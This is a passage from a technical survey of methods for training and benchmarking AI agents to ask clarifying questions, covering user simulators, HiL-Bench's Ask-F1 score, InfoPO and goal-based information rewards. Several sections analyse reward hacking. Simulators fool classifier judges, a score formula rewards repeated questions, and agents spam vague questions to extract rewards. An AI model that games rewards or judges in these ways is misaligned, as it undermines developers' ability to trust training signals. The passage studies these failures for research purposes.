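The researchers capped the score at 5 because, in preliminary runs, the simulator had learned to write messages that the judge found more human than real ones. The cap limits this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a score of 5 still earns 0.67, while a score of 4, where the judge can't tell the two apart, earns 0.5. Human judges took the trained simulator's chat messages for the real ones 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time. A perfect imitation would average 50%, so the simulator may still have been exaggerating whatever makes a chat message look human.

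Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem more directly in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They rewarded a simulator when a small classifier labelled its messages as written by a real person. When they kept the classifier fixed, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. This makes it poorly suited to training an agent to ask questions, because a user who says everything at once leaves the agent nothing to ask about.

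They therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps on both the simulator's latest conversations and earlier ones. They also reward the simulator for conveying every part of its goal. It could earn this reward by paraphrasing its instructions, so they give it a vaguer description of the goal than the one they score it against. They count a conversation as valid if it ended properly, passed a basic quality check, conveyed at least 80% of the goal and fooled at least one of three classifiers. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, a fine-tuned model by Suh and colleagues. Yet training with that earlier simulator had produced an assistant people preferred, so validity in this sense may not reliably predict how useful a simulator is for training. Rewarding complete coverage also favours simulated users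 who eventually reveal everything, which many real users don't do.

### Adversarial users and unfamiliar simulators

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes another approach, StressSim, which searches for the most difficult simulated user who still has the same goal. One language model tracks which parts of the user's goal are complete, a second plans the user's next move and a third writes the message. The planner may have the user hold back information until later, press the agent on an unresolved point or make a deliberate mistake. For each task, the system rewrites the planner's instructions over four rounds, using 20 trial conversations, and keeps the versions that make the agent fail most.

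To stop the simulated user from making the agent fail through an impossible task, the search heavily penalizes conversations in which the user fails to state or confirm a required piece of information, contradicts themselves, repeats themselves too much or stops pursuing the goal. On tau-bench's retail tasks, StressSim reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 58.8% to 38.4%. The estimated chance of succeeding in all of four conversations fell from 32% to 10%.

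Because these users make mistakes, they can show the value of checking for misunderstandings, which a cooperative simulator would not show. But language models judge whether a conversation is valid, so a stronger search might find simulated users that pass this check but behave as no customer would. The rule about required information also excludes users who don't know the answer. Sharma and colleagues present StressSim as a way to test agents. Training with it would raise the problems that Bao and colleagues had with masked replies, and an agent prepared for the worst user might ask ordinary users too many questions.

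The easiest safeguard is to test the agent with a simulator it hasn't trained with, as *InfoPO* does. In LOGIGEN's experiment, this revealed a decline that neither the training reward nor a test with the original simulator showed. The result depends on which second simulator is used, however. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, adding personas to the role-playing model reduced the apparent gain only from 20 points to 17, while switching to a simulator fine-tuned on human messages reduced it to 12. A large drop with the new simulator is a good reason to distrust the training, although a small drop is weak evidence that people will benefit. As a compromise, Suh and colleagues suggest that developers occasionally collect new conversations between people and the latest version of the agent and use them to retrain the simulator.

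## Scoring questions by precision and recall

An agent can benefit from asking vague questions if the simulated user volunteers information. In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, released HiL-Bench, a benchmark meant to prevent this. The agent gets an answer only if it asks for a specific missing fact, and questions that don't identify one lower its score. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues claim in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that the score's structure "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". They also trained a model on a reward derived from the score.

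### Gaps that surface during the work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes a large codebase, and half come from BIRD, where it answers a question about a database by writing a SQL query. The original tasks came with complete instructions. Human annotators then removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts that each task depends on. Each gap is a blocker, and the benchmark has 1,131 of them, an average of 3.8 per task.

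Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. For example, one request is for the number of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", a region whose boundaries people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names schools in the south.

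The annotators followed seven criteria, most of which are meant to stop an agent from succeeding without asking. A blocker must make a correct solution impossible until somebody resolves it, and it must have one exact answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer anywhere, and there must be too many possibilities for it to guess. A setting such as three retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced developer would guess it. Resolving one blocker also can't reveal the answer to another. Automated checks then confirmed that reference models passed a task at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

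Agents discover most blockers only while working, which Elfeki and colleagues call *progressive discovery*. A request for schools with a high overall rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. To check that agents need to explore, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and let it ask questions, but withheld the databases and their documentation. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request.

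This makes it hard to score well by asking the same questions at the start of every task. The test covered one model and only the SQL tasks, but the difference is very large.

### How a question earns credit

The agent asks its questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses a registry that holds a description of each blocker, its exact answer and several ways of asking for it. The language model Llama 3.3 70B compares the agent's question with the registry. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The model never writes its own reply, so the agent can't get extra hints from it.

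A question that is too broad, such as "Can you tell me more about the ratings?", counts as irrelevant and gets no information. "Which of the seven columns is the overall rating?" is specific enough to get the answer. A question that only partly overlaps with a blocker counts as relevant if a helpful person would naturally supply the missing fact in reply. If a question covers several blockers, the tool answers only the one the question targets most directly.

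This last rule stops an agent from collecting every answer with one long message. But a colleague can easily answer three clear questions in one message, and HiL-Bench requires the agent to send three. An agent trained there could learn to interrupt people three times when once would be enough, which they may dislike.

Two quantities go into the score:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

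recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

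Perfunctory and redundant questions lower precision under these rules. "Shall I go ahead?" targets no blocker. Neither does a question about something already in the instructions, because the registry contains only facts that the agent can't find elsewhere. CLARITI's reward needed a separate check for redundant questions.

The same rules penalize sensible questions that the annotators didn't anticipate. For example, an agent might ask whether the pit-stop query should leave out drivers who retired from the race. An analyst might welcome the question, but if it isn't in the registry, it counts the same as a useless one. Precision therefore measures how well an agent finds the gaps that annotators made, which may differ from how well it finds gaps in real requests.

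The judge that matches questions to blockers is fairly accurate. The researchers compared its decisions with those of two human annotators, with a third settling disagreements. When the judge accepted a question, it was right 97% of the time, and it accepted 91% of the questions that the annotators considered relevant. The paper justifies a higher target for the first figure by arguing that rejecting valid questions does more damage than accepting bad ones, but that argument supports a higher target for the second figure.

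Rejecting 9% of good questions matters because a task usually has several blockers. If the errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers gets all four answers on the first attempt only 69% of the time. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision.

### What leading models scored

The models ran in the same harness, SWE-Agent, with a prompt telling them that a knowledgeable person was available. Pass@3 is the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts. These are the latest published results for both kinds of task combined:

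| Model | Pass@3 | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
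| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

Newer models have replaced most of these models. Scale AI's online leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, is older than the table and doesn't include GPT-5.5. It gives margins of error of about five percentage points for the top models' pass rates, so GPT-5.5's lead in pass rate could be due to chance. Its lead in Ask-F1 is larger.

With all the answers supplied in advance, the four models in the original experiment passed between 86.0% and 90.7% of the SQL tasks and between 67.3% and 84.7% of the software tasks. When they had to ask, the best results were 39.3% and 9.4%, both by Claude Opus 4.6. (The running text of the paper gives 38% and 12%, which doesn't match its own table.)

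Pass rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers on the SQL tasks. At that rate, an agent would resolve all four blockers in a typical task only 14% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. The need to resolve every blocker also explains why recall predicts the pass rate better than Ask-F1 does. The ten models rank in almost the same order by recall as by pass rate, with three pairs of neighbours swapped. Precision has little connection with passing. Kimi K2.6 has the highest precision in the table and passes 15% of tasks, while GLM-5.1 passes 21% with one of the lowest.

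Precision is included in the score to protect the user's time, but neither precision nor Ask-F1 measures how many questions the user had to answer. Scale AI attributes the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 to GLM asking fewer questions and making better use of the answers, but the published figures imply that GLM asks more. To resolve 42% of 3.8 blockers with 23% precision, GLM must ask about seven questions per task, while Gemini's figures imply fewer than five.

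Ask-F1 also gives no credit for other forms of deference, such as stopping and telling the user that the task can't be done. Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude was the only model to state this, and that in 45% of its "alignment" failures it recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. They interpret this as Claude noticing uncertainty without acting on it. But the 45% comes from only 20 failures on SQL tasks in which Claude had no way to ask. With the asking tool, the share was 40%, also of 20 failures.

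### How well the score resists gaming

Under Ask-F1, the crudest strategy, asking questions at random, may eventually resolve every blocker but still scores low. Ask-F1 is less suited to handling an agent that asks too many questions, but not absurdly many.

Suppose a task has *n* blockers and the agent asks *q* questions, of which *k* are relevant and each resolves a different blocker. The formula then simplifies to

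Ask-F1 = 2*k* ÷ (*q* + *n*)

Each additional question adds 1 to the denominator and, if it finds a new blocker, 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of finding a new blocker is more than half the current Ask-F1. That threshold is about 27% for an agent scoring 53%, and about 7% for the agent that asked 50 questions and scored 14.5%.

So the penalty for a wasted question is smallest for the agents that waste the most questions. The value-of-a-question formula gives no reason for this, since a user's time is worth the same whether the agent has asked well or badly so far. The threshold also doesn't account for how much the answer would improve the result or how long the user needs to answer.

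Ask-F1 can also favour an agent that is sure to fail. On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks two good questions and guesses the rest scores 57%, but fails because it needed all five answers. An agent that asks 15 questions and resolves all five blockers can complete the task, but scores 50%. A user who cares about the result would probably prefer the second agent, despite its ten wasted questions.

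As written, the formula also lets an agent raise its score by repeating relevant questions, because precision counts every relevant question, including repeats, whereas recall counts each blocker once. Suppose an agent has resolved two of five blockers with eight questions. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 40% and its Ask-F1 is 30.8%. If it then repeats one of its relevant questions eight times, ten of its 16 questions are relevant. Precision rises to 62.5% and Ask-F1 to 48.8%, although the agent has learned nothing new and the user has answered the same question nine times. If repeats counted as irrelevant, Ask-F1 would instead fall to 19.0%.

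The paper doesn't state whether the scoring program removes repeats, but its figures suggest that repeats didn't inflate the results. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per SQL task, and 54.3% of them, or about 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of 4.0 blockers, which is also about 2.4. If it had earned credit for repeats, the first number would be higher. The two numbers also agree, within rounding, for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both kinds of task. Either the agents hardly ever repeated a successful question, or the program gave no credit when they did. Credit for repeats is therefore a flaw in the published definition and not a known exploit. A developer who uses the formula for training can fix it by counting each blocker once.

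A developer can also raise the results by changing the prompt, without any training. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's researchers ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 asked 0.5 questions per attempt and had a pass@3 of 7%. The researchers then told it that it "MUST ask" and would fail the task otherwise, and forbade it to infer missing facts from the codebase. With these instructions, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. The change was smaller for Claude Code, which asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%.

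These are real gains on HiL-Bench, where every task has blockers and the codebase never contains the answer. In ordinary work the codebase often does contain the answer, but under the rule against inference, the agent has to ask anyway. Trinh and colleagues found that agents still missed many blockers even with such changes, so they had good reason to push for more questions. But they report no test on fully specified tasks, where the same prompt could make an agent ask needlessly. A company that chose its prompt by HiL-Bench pass rate could make its agent worse for users whose requests are already clear.

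### The reward used in training

Elfeki and colleagues didn't train on Ask-F1 itself, because a single score at the end of a long task gives a model little to learn from. They used a simpler reward with a part for each question and a part for the whole task:

reward = 0.3 · (new blockers found) − 0.1 · (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (blockers found ÷ all blockers)

This closes the loophole for repeats, since asking again about a resolved blocker costs 0.1. It also fixes how sure an agent has to be before a question is worth asking. Counting only the first two terms, a question with a chance *p* of finding a new blocker earns

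0.3*p* − 0.1 · (1 − *p*) = 0.4*p* − 0.1

on average, which is positive when *p* is above 25%. The last term makes asking more attractive. On a task with four blockers, each one found adds another 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and a question pays when *p* is above about 15%. With three blockers the threshold is about 14%, and with five it is about 17%.

The table compares the metric and the reward on a task with five blockers. It sets Ask-F1 to 0 for an agent that asks nothing and follows the published definition for repeated questions.

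| Questions asked | Blockers found | Ask-F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 57% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 0.4 |
| The same 8, plus 8 repeats | 2 | 49% | −0.4 |
| 50 | 4 | 15% | −2.6 |

Ask-F1 and the reward are both highest for an agent that asks exactly the five right questions and low for one that asks 50, but they rank the agents in between differently. The agent that resolves all five blockers with 15 questions earns more reward than the one that asks two good questions and guesses the rest, although its Ask-F1 is lower. The reward is arguably the better measure here, since the task needs all five answers.

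But as the agent improves, the reward sets a lower bar for asking than Ask-F1 does. On a task with four blockers, one hit offsets five misses, however well the agent is already doing. Under Ask-F1, the chance of success needed to justify a question rises with the score, and it passes the reward's 15% threshold once the score is above about 31%. Suppose an agent with an Ask-F1 of 46% considers a question with a 20% chance of finding a new blocker. Asking it adds 0.03 to the expected reward but lowers the expected Ask-F1. Further training on the reward could therefore lower the agent's Ask-F1 by teaching it to ask more questions like this.

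At the other extreme, an agent whose questions hit less than about 15% of the time earns the most by never asking. Elfeki and colleagues set the last term to 0 when the agent finds no blockers and write that this prevents the agent from learning never to ask, but the share of blockers found is already 0 in that case, so the rule can't have that effect. The 0.3 reward for each hit does encourage asking, but only if the agent already hits often enough.

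The reward also gives no credit for completing the task, so an agent that asks five perfect questions and then gives up earns the full 2.5. Cursor's model faced the opposite incentive, since its reward came from edits, but this reward has the same flaw because the credit for a question doesn't depend on what the agent does with the answer.

### What the trained model learned

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, separately on SQL and software tasks. Each time they used 120 tasks for training and kept 30 for testing. Both precision and recall rose on the test tasks, and so did the pass rate:

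| | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL tasks | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software tasks | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The rise in the pass rate is the most encouraging result, because the reward didn't include it. The model used at least some of the answers it collected to write queries and code that passed the tests.

However, on 30 tasks, a rise from 11% to 24% means only about four more tasks solved, and a rise from 1% to 7% means about two. One percent of 30 tasks is less than one task, so the percentages must average over extra attempts or come from a larger set of tasks, but the paper doesn't explain which. It also reports no repeated training runs. The rise in Ask-F1 is based on more data, since 30 tasks contain more than 100 blockers.

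The skill also carried over between the two kinds of task. According to the paper's chart, the model trained only on software tasks reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on SQL tasks, up from 18% before training. The model trained only on SQL tasks reached about 12% on software tasks, up from 4%. Both gains were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it", and that this is a general skill rather than a set of task-specific habits.

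The transfer is good evidence that the model didn't just memorize facts about databases. It is weaker evidence for a general skill, because both kinds of task used the same criteria for creating blockers and the same judge for deciding which questions counted, and every task had several gaps to find. A model could do better on both by learning to ask more often, that annotators tend to remove exact thresholds, or that the judge accepts questions phrased in a certain way. The paper doesn't report how many questions the trained model asked or compare this reward with a simpler one, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

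The last possibility is that the judge releases a stored answer to a question a person would find too vague. This would be a milder form of the simulator hacking suspected in LOGIGEN, because the judge can't add hints. Having people decide which questions deserve an answer would reveal whether this happens.

The trained model wasn't tested with human users, so the results don't show whether people would find its questions useful or how many they would tolerate. Users would also know less than the registry, which has an exact answer for every blocker. If a user could answer nine out of ten of these questions, an agent that asked perfectly about four blockers would get all four answers only 66% of the time. Otherwise, it would have to decide what to do without a missing answer, which HiL-Bench never requires of an agent that asks the right question.

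## Rewarding questions for the information they bring

HiL-Bench can separate good questions from useless ones because annotators listed every gap beforehand. Most training tasks have no such list. Another approach is to reward a question only if the answer changes what the agent does. In principle, this rules out perfunctory and redundant questions.

*InfoPO*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns this idea into a training method of the same name. Suppose an agent asks good questions, learns exactly what the user wants and then fails at the last step. GRPO would give every message in that attempt the same low score, but InfoPO would still give the questions some credit.

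### Scoring the next action twice

InfoPO waits until the agent has received a reply and taken its next action. It then computes how likely the agent was to produce exactly that action with the reply in view. Next, it replaces the reply with the words "No information found." and computes the likelihood of the same action again. The reward for the question is the average difference over the *L* tokens of the action:

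*r* = (1 ÷ *L*) · Σ [log *P*(*y_k* | *h*, reply) − log *P*(*y_k* | *h*, placeholder)]

Here *h* is the conversation up to and including the question, and *y_k* is the *k*th token of the next action. Each probability is also conditioned on the action's earlier tokens. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The agent holds no extra conversations, but the extra calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long.

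Suppose the agent in the rollback example asks which release the engineer means, hears "the live one", and issues a four-token command whose last token names the live release. The agent gives that token a probability of 95% with the reply and 75% with the placeholder, so the token contributes ln(0.95 ÷ 0.75) = 0.24. If the other three tokens are equally likely either way, they contribute nothing, and the reward is 0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.06. If the engineer had already named the live release, the probability would be 95% with or without the reply, and the question would earn 0.

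The researchers checked whether the reward behaves this way on τ²-bench. They labelled actions as meaningless if, for example, they repeated an earlier question or contained an invalid command. Meaningless actions received an average reward of 0.017, compared with 0.380 for good actions. But any message that wasn't empty or repeated counted as good, so the check covers only the most obvious kinds of waste.

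### Mixing information with task outcomes

InfoPO adds the information reward to the usual reward for completing the task. It first standardizes both within a group of five attempts, so that each measures how far an attempt or a turn is above or below the group's average. It then combines them:

credit = outcome credit + β · *g* · information credit

*g* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(σ ÷ *T*))

The setting β scales the weight given to information. The gate *g* depends on σ, the standard deviation of the task scores within the group, and on a second setting, *T*. When all five attempts score the same, σ is 0 and *g* is one half, so the weight reaches its maximum, half of β.

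On UserGym, a collection of eight interactive tasks such as travel planning and guessing games, both settings were 0.5, so the information weight is at most 0.25. If two attempts succeed with a score of 1 and three fail with 0, σ is 0.49, *g* is 0.27, and the weight falls to about 0.14. On τ²-bench, *T* was only 0.05, so the same mix of successes and failures reduces the weight almost to zero.

The gate is meant to help when GRPO gets no learning signal because every attempt in a group scored the same. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, which proposes a related reward for search agents, calls this "advantage collapse". It is common early in training. With Qwen2.5 7B, it affected 38% of groups on UserGym, 31% on ColBench (a benchmark for writing programs together with a user) and 76% on τ²-bench.

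In these groups the outcome credit is zero, so the information term alone determines which turns the training reinforces. The gate treats five failures and five successes the same way. If every attempt at a fully specified task succeeds, InfoPO still favours the turns whose feedback most changed the next action, and these may include questions the agent didn't need to ask.

### What the two theorems establish

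The first theorem is that the average reward equals the conditional mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, given the conversation so far. This quantity measures how much the action depends on the reply.

However, the theorem applies to a slightly different reward. That reward compares the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its average behaviour over the replies the user might have given, whereas the training reward compares it with behaviour after the placeholder. The difference could matter for approval requests. An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" and reads "No information found." may well wait. Suppose it goes ahead 30% of the time after the placeholder, 95% of the time after a yes, and never after a no. Counting only the decision to go ahead, the training reward for a yes is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.30) = 1.15. But if the user says yes 97% of the time,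 the agent goes ahead 92% of the time on average, and the theorem's reward for a yes is only ln(0.95 ÷ 0.92) = 0.03.

The reward used in training can therefore be high for a perfunctory question that would earn almost nothing under the theorem's version, because the placeholder removes the answer but leaves the question in place, so the agent is never compared with one that didn't ask. This follows from the formula, and the paper doesn't report how approval requests fared. It compares four placeholders, including random tokens, and finds that the average reward changes by less than 7%, but none of the four represents the replies a user might give.

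The second theorem concerns a user with one of *M* equally likely intents. To identify the intent with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent needs an expected total information reward of at least

ln *M* − *h*(δ) − δ · ln(*M* − 1)

where *h*(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) accounts for the uncertainty about whether the agent is right. With eight intents and 90% success, δ is 0.1 and the minimum is 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19 = 1.56 nats. A yes-or-no answer carries at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the agent needs at least three of them. An agent that just guesses succeeds one time in eight and needs no information at all.

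This shows that information is necessary for success but not that it is sufficient. An agent can collect far more than 1.56 nats of information unrelated to the intent, and in a real task it can learn the intent and still do the work badly. In the paper's experiment, for example, Qwen3 4B trained on the information reward alone had an average score of 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326. When the task reward was included, it reached 0.481.

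### Gains over other training methods

The paper compares InfoPO with three GRPO-based methods on UserGym, ColBench and τ²-bench, and its abstract reports gains of 14% to 16%. Based on the averages in its table, InfoPO scored 11% higher than the best of the three with Qwen2.5 7B (0.455 against 0.410) and 16% higher with Qwen3 4B (0.481 against 0.416). Each average combines 13 scores that don't all use the same scale.

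The clearest improvement was on ColBench, where 42.6% of programs from Qwen2.5 7B passed every test, compared with 35.2% under the best of the other methods. The gains on τ²-bench were only one or two percentage points, although the information reward might have been expected to help most there because identical outcomes were most common. But τ²-bench also had the longest conversations and few training tasks, and the researchers gave information its lowest weight on that benchmark.

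It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the information reward. The paper tests versions without the gate, without the task reward and without standardizing the information reward, but no version that removes only the information reward. The three competing methods differ from InfoPO in more than this reward.

The researchers also replaced GPT-4o-mini, the simulated user in training, with the stronger GPT-4.1. The average score of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.552 to 0.558 on UserGym, from 0.480 to 0.502 on ColBench and from 0.173 to 0.215 on τ²-bench. Giving GPT-4o-mini more careful instructions also raised all three scores. InfoPO therefore didn't depend on the quirks of one simulated user in the way LOGIGEN's low-temperature agent did. But both changes made the user more capable or more helpful, and neither tested a user who is vague, forgetful or wrong. The researchers didn't try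 the other training methods with the new users, so we don't know whether InfoPO would have kept its lead.

### A test for gaming with broad questions

A broad question can bring a long reply that greatly changes the agent's next action. To find out whether InfoPO rewards such questions, the researchers sorted questions into two groups. A *targeted* question asks for at least one item on a predefined list for the task, such as a phone number or an order ID. A *generic* question, such as "How can I help you today?", asks for none of the listed items. The researchers then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, with and without the gate.

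| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top tenth | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Gap after matching for length | +0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The length-matched gap is the difference in reward between targeted and generic questions that received responses of similar length. With the gate, targeted questions earned 0.319 more, so their advantage didn't come from drawing longer responses. Without the gate, they earned slightly less than generic ones.

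This is good evidence that InfoPO as a whole favours specific questions. It is also evidence that the information reward can't ensure this alone, because the same formula rewarded generic questions more without the gate. Even with the gate, a generic question received more than half the reward of a targeted one.

The comparison may not show that making the gate *adaptive* helps. The gate never exceeds one half, so if the version without it used the full β, that version gave information at least twice as much weight. A smaller fixed weight might have worked as well as the gate. In a separate test, raising β to 2.0, from the usual range of 0.1 to 0.5, made performance clearly worse.

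The labels also don't reflect whether the agent needed to ask. "What is your order number?" counts as targeted even if the user had already given the number or the agent could have found it in the database.

### Credit for the wrong answers

InfoPO calculates the information reward the same way for a customer's reply and a database's output, and subtracts nothing for the customer's time. Suppose a customer has given an email address, and the shop's database lists the order number under it. The agent can look the number up or ask the customer for it. Both routes earn the same information reward if the agent then issues the same command with the same probabilities.

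In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), an agent first decides whether to ask the user or check the facts by other means. A question-writer shared by both routes then earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal if the agent asks, or about the correct next action if it checks. This helps if the first decision is right, but if the agent wrongly asks the user for something it could have checked, the question can still earn credit for revealing part of the goal.

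A question can earn more reward when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the engineer misreads the question and says "the test one", and the agent rolls back the test release. The probability of that choice was 25% with the placeholder and is 95% with the reply. Counting only the token that names the release, the question earns ln(0.95 ÷ 0.25) = 1.34, over five times the 0.24 it would have earned from the correct answer. The failed rollback would lower the outcome credit if other attempts succeeded, but if all five failed, nothing would offset the 1.34.

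The way the agent responds to an answer can also inflate the reward. Many language models begin by restating what the user said. The restated words are far more likely when the model can see the answer than when it can't, so any question with a distinctive answer earns credit, whether or not the answer affects the work.

### Measuring progress towards a known goal

These problems arise because InfoPO measures how much the agent changes without measuring whether it changes in the right direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* measures the direction too. Its reward is

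*R* = average log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log *P*(goal | conversation)

where each average runs over the tokens of a written description of what the user wants. The agent doesn't see this description, but the training program does. In the rollback example, the engineer's mistaken answer would lower the agent's belief in the live release from 75% to 5%, so the question would earn ln(0.05 ÷ 0.75) = −2.71 instead of 1.34.

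In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a particular gift card. The agent earns 0.65 for asking how she wants to pay, because her answer contains the gift card's number, which is part of the goal. It earns −0.05 for asking her to confirm the colour and size she has already chosen, which is worse than the 0 it earns for asking nothing.

The reward still failed in the researchers' first experiments. The simulated user was cooperative and revealed the next part of the goal when asked questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The agent soon learned to ask such questions over and over, which earned high rewards in training but didn't work on more complex tasks. The paper gives no figures for this, but the researchers observed the behaviour, whereas most of the exploits discussed above are only inferred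 from the incentives. They solved the problem with a stricter simulated user that answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

A small model, trained with the stricter simulator, wrote clarifying questions for a separate agent. Across five agents on tau-bench, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without clarification to about 27% with the trained model. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, of which there were only 50. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, training reduced how often the question-writing model stepped in from 4.2 to 1.3 times per task and raised the success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. Replacing the information reward with a language model's rating of question quality gave a success rate of 13.2%.

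The reward has no term for the user's effort either. Only the question-writer's prompt forbids asking for data that tools can retrieve. A random seven-digit number carries up to 16 nats of information, while learning which of two releases to roll back gives at most 0.69, even if the whole task depends on that choice. An agent could therefore earn more by asking for a number in the company's own records than by asking which release to roll back.

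Splitting a question into several smaller ones doesn't raise the total reward if each is rewarded for the change in belief since the previous one. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) uses a reward of this kind. A fixed model estimates the probability of each user type, and the agent's reward is the increase in the probability of the true type. If three questions raise it from 40% to 50%, 65% and then 80%, the agent earns 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.4, the same as for one question that raises it from 40% to 80%. But the reward doesn't penalize the two extra interruptions.

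Designers must also choose which model measures the belief. InfoPO and the tau-bench experiments use the model in training, so the measure changes as the agent learns. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* compares this with using a frozen copy. Its agent answers questions about financial tables, and the reward is the rise in the log-probability that the scoring model assigns to the known correct answer. With the frozen copy, the agent's answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct ones, and it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous queries. With the model in training, these figures fell to 0.607 and 23%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

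In the same paper, the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, and only one of the eight replies they checked matched what the user was supposed to mean. An agent trained with this user asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. The researchers think the wrong replies weakened the reward for good questions. A reward tied to the goal can discourage a sensible question because the user answered it badly. InfoPO has the opposite weakness, since it can reward the question for the same bad answer.

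Both goal-based methods need somebody to write down the goal or the correct answer before training. Benchmarks supply one. Fixing it in advance, as Armstrong and colleagues proposed, also means that an agent gains nothing by asking leading questions. Live use usually has no such record, and a training program can't measure progress towards a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

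## Task outcomes, question prices and tasks that need no question

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so an agent is never wrong to ask for help. To test whether an agent knows when to ask, evaluators also need tasks that it should complete without asking.

### The score of an agent that always asks

One way to test this is to give agents a mixture of complete and underspecified tasks, ideally two versions of the same task, and record on which ones they ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, treats asking as a prediction that something is missing. If the agent asks on an underspecified task, that is a hit, and if it asks on a complete task, that is a false alarm. The usual scores follow:

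precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ underspecified tasks

accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all tasks

F1 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, but it counts tasks instead of questions.

The always-ask policy shows how little some of these scores mean on their own. It scores a hit on every underspecified task and a false alarm on every complete one, so its results depend only on the mixture:

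| Always-ask policy | 50 of 100 tasks underspecified | 90 of 100 tasks underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the agent asks when something is missing, and how often it doesn't ask when nothing is missing. An agent that always asks and an agent that never asks both score 50%, because each gets 100% on one rate and 0% on the other, regardless of what share of the tasks have something missing.

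Balanced accuracy still treats a missed question and a needless one as equally bad, though missing a question is worse when the task is something like deleting a database. A benchmark should therefore report the asking rate separately for complete and underspecified tasks, along with the number of each and the score of the always-ask policy. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether an F1 of 90% is excellent or worse than the score from asking every time.

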